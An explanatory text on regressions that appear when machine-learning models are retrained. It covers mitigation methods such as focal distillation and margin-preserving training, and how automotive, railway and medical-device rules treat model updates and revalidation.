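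Retraining can introduce thousands of regressions in a large test set, even when engineers add no data, because training starts from random values and can end at many different solutions. These solutions have similar average errors but make their mistakes on different images.

In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) tested a more realistic update, with a larger network and twice as many categories. The error on the old categories fell by more than three percentage points, but 6.14% of the images were classified correctly before the update and incorrectly after it. The table compares these updates with versions trained with methods designed to prevent regressions.

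| Update | Old error | New error | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, trained again | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| The same, with focal distillation | 30.24% | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Ensembles of networks, old and new | 26.07% | 25.98% | 1.70% |
| Larger network, more categories | 25.55% | 22.32% | 6.14% |
| The same, with margin-preserving training | 25.55% | 19.84% | 3.49% |

Focal distillation penalises the new model during training when its outputs differ from the old model's, with an extra penalty on examples that the old model got right. This weighting pushes the new model less strongly to copy the old model's mistakes. An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks, which cancels out some of their errors. The ensemble had the fewest regressions here, but it needed about 15 times as many parameters, and the old model had to be an ensemble too.

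Margin-preserving training is meant to keep new categories from crowding the old ones. During training, it adds a fixed bonus to the scores of the new categories, so the network has to separate the old categories by a wider margin to overcome it. This margin remains when the developers remove the bonus for use. The method also copies correct answers from the old model and from a separately trained new one, to limit the loss of accuracy on the new categories. It roughly halves the regressions, but a rate of 3.49% is still far too high for a safety function if the regressions include critical cases.

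*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports many regressions when developers retrain a model on its old data plus new examples. Blending the weights (adjustable values) of the old and new models reduces these regressions. A blend closer to the old model should preserve more of its behaviour, but may also lose more of what the new model learned from the added examples.

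In tests on language models, *MUSCLE* (2024) found more regressions when the accuracy gain was smaller. A team that retrains often for small gains may therefore do a lot of testing for little benefit.

If developers could predict which inputs the old model handles correctly but the new one does not, they could send those to the old model. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested ways to predict these regressions in open language models. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125, and the new versions failed on 10 to 17 of those. Measures such as the model's confidence helped predict regressions, but none worked best for every task and update. Keeping the old model as a fallback is still promising, but the function that chooses between the models would need testing like any other monitor.

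After retraining a model, engineers have to repeat its robustness tests as well as check its accuracy on ordinary images. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updates that lose robustness on inputs where the old model was robust. For example, a retrained weld-inspection model might still recognise a defect in a sharp photograph but miss it in a slightly altered copy that the old version handled correctly.

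The best way to test for regressions is to run both versions on the same cases and list every difference. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) illustrates this with two updates that change the overall result on ten cases by the same amount, though one causes one regression and the other causes three. The team should also check how serious each regression is.

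By the 3/n rule, the team needs 3,000 independent cases from outside the training data, with no regressions, to show with 95% confidence that an update breaks fewer than 0.1% of the stop-sign cases that used to work. Testing the component alone can't reveal a fault in how it interacts with other software, as in Waymo's school-bus regression.

### What the rules require

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards from a function that works as designed but isn't good enough, such as a camera system that doesn't work well in glare. Under ISO 21448, developers can improve the system, restrict its use, hand control to the driver or reduce foreseeable misuse. They then update the specification and repeat the risk analysis and testing. Restriction and retraining therefore require the same steps, though restriction should leave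 less to test.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both standards to AI. Salako and Muhammad describe it as guidance for building convincing arguments that AI-based systems in vehicles are safe. For updates, ISO 26262 also requires developers to control changes and record which configuration they tested. Without these records, nobody could tell which version of a network a test result applies to.

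DIN DKE SPEC 99004 (2025) sets out the steps for defining and maintaining an ODD for railways. It is partly meant to help developers work out which sensors or data they need to detect that a system has left its domain.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues warn that retraining after data drift also means a costly change to the ODD. This is convincing when the drift has taken the component into new conditions. If the developers retrain only to correct a weakness inside the existing ODD, they may not need to change its limits, although they do need to change the tests. Restricting the operating domain always changes the ODD, so it always requires the paperwork for that change. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues hope that standard procedures will reduce the cost. For now, they write, railways use AI only in functions that are not critical to safety.

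Some rules require comparing the new system with the old one. French railway law requires that a changed system be at least as safe overall as it was before, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can clear a medical device that is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues object that such rules don't specify how much weight to give the old evidence. They argue that, in practice, assessors tend to accept all of it or none.

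The FDA also lets manufacturers get certain updates approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, the procedure for making and testing them, and their likely risks and benefits. A manufacturer that follows the plan can release an updated model without a new application, but a change outside the plan may need one. For a chest X-ray classifier, the plan might allow retraining on images from more hospitals, as long as accuracy does not fall at any hospital, either for patients with the disease or for those without it.

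Approving a change in advance removes the wait for approval, but the change must still be tested. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends repeating every test from before the first release whenever developers refine a model. *High Time for Pathology AI* asks laboratories to assess the impact of each change and revalidate where necessary. The stricter advice suits retraining better, since retraining can make a model worse on cases unrelated to the reason for the update. The more flexible approach is reasonable for workflow changes that don't alter the images or the model.

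*High Time for Pathology AI* also recommends finding the cause of a decline before deciding to retrain, and having a plan for going back to the previous version. That version has an established record, which a new one lacks. But if the laboratory has changed its scanner since that version was in use, the record is based on images from the old scanner, and the previous version needs testing again too.
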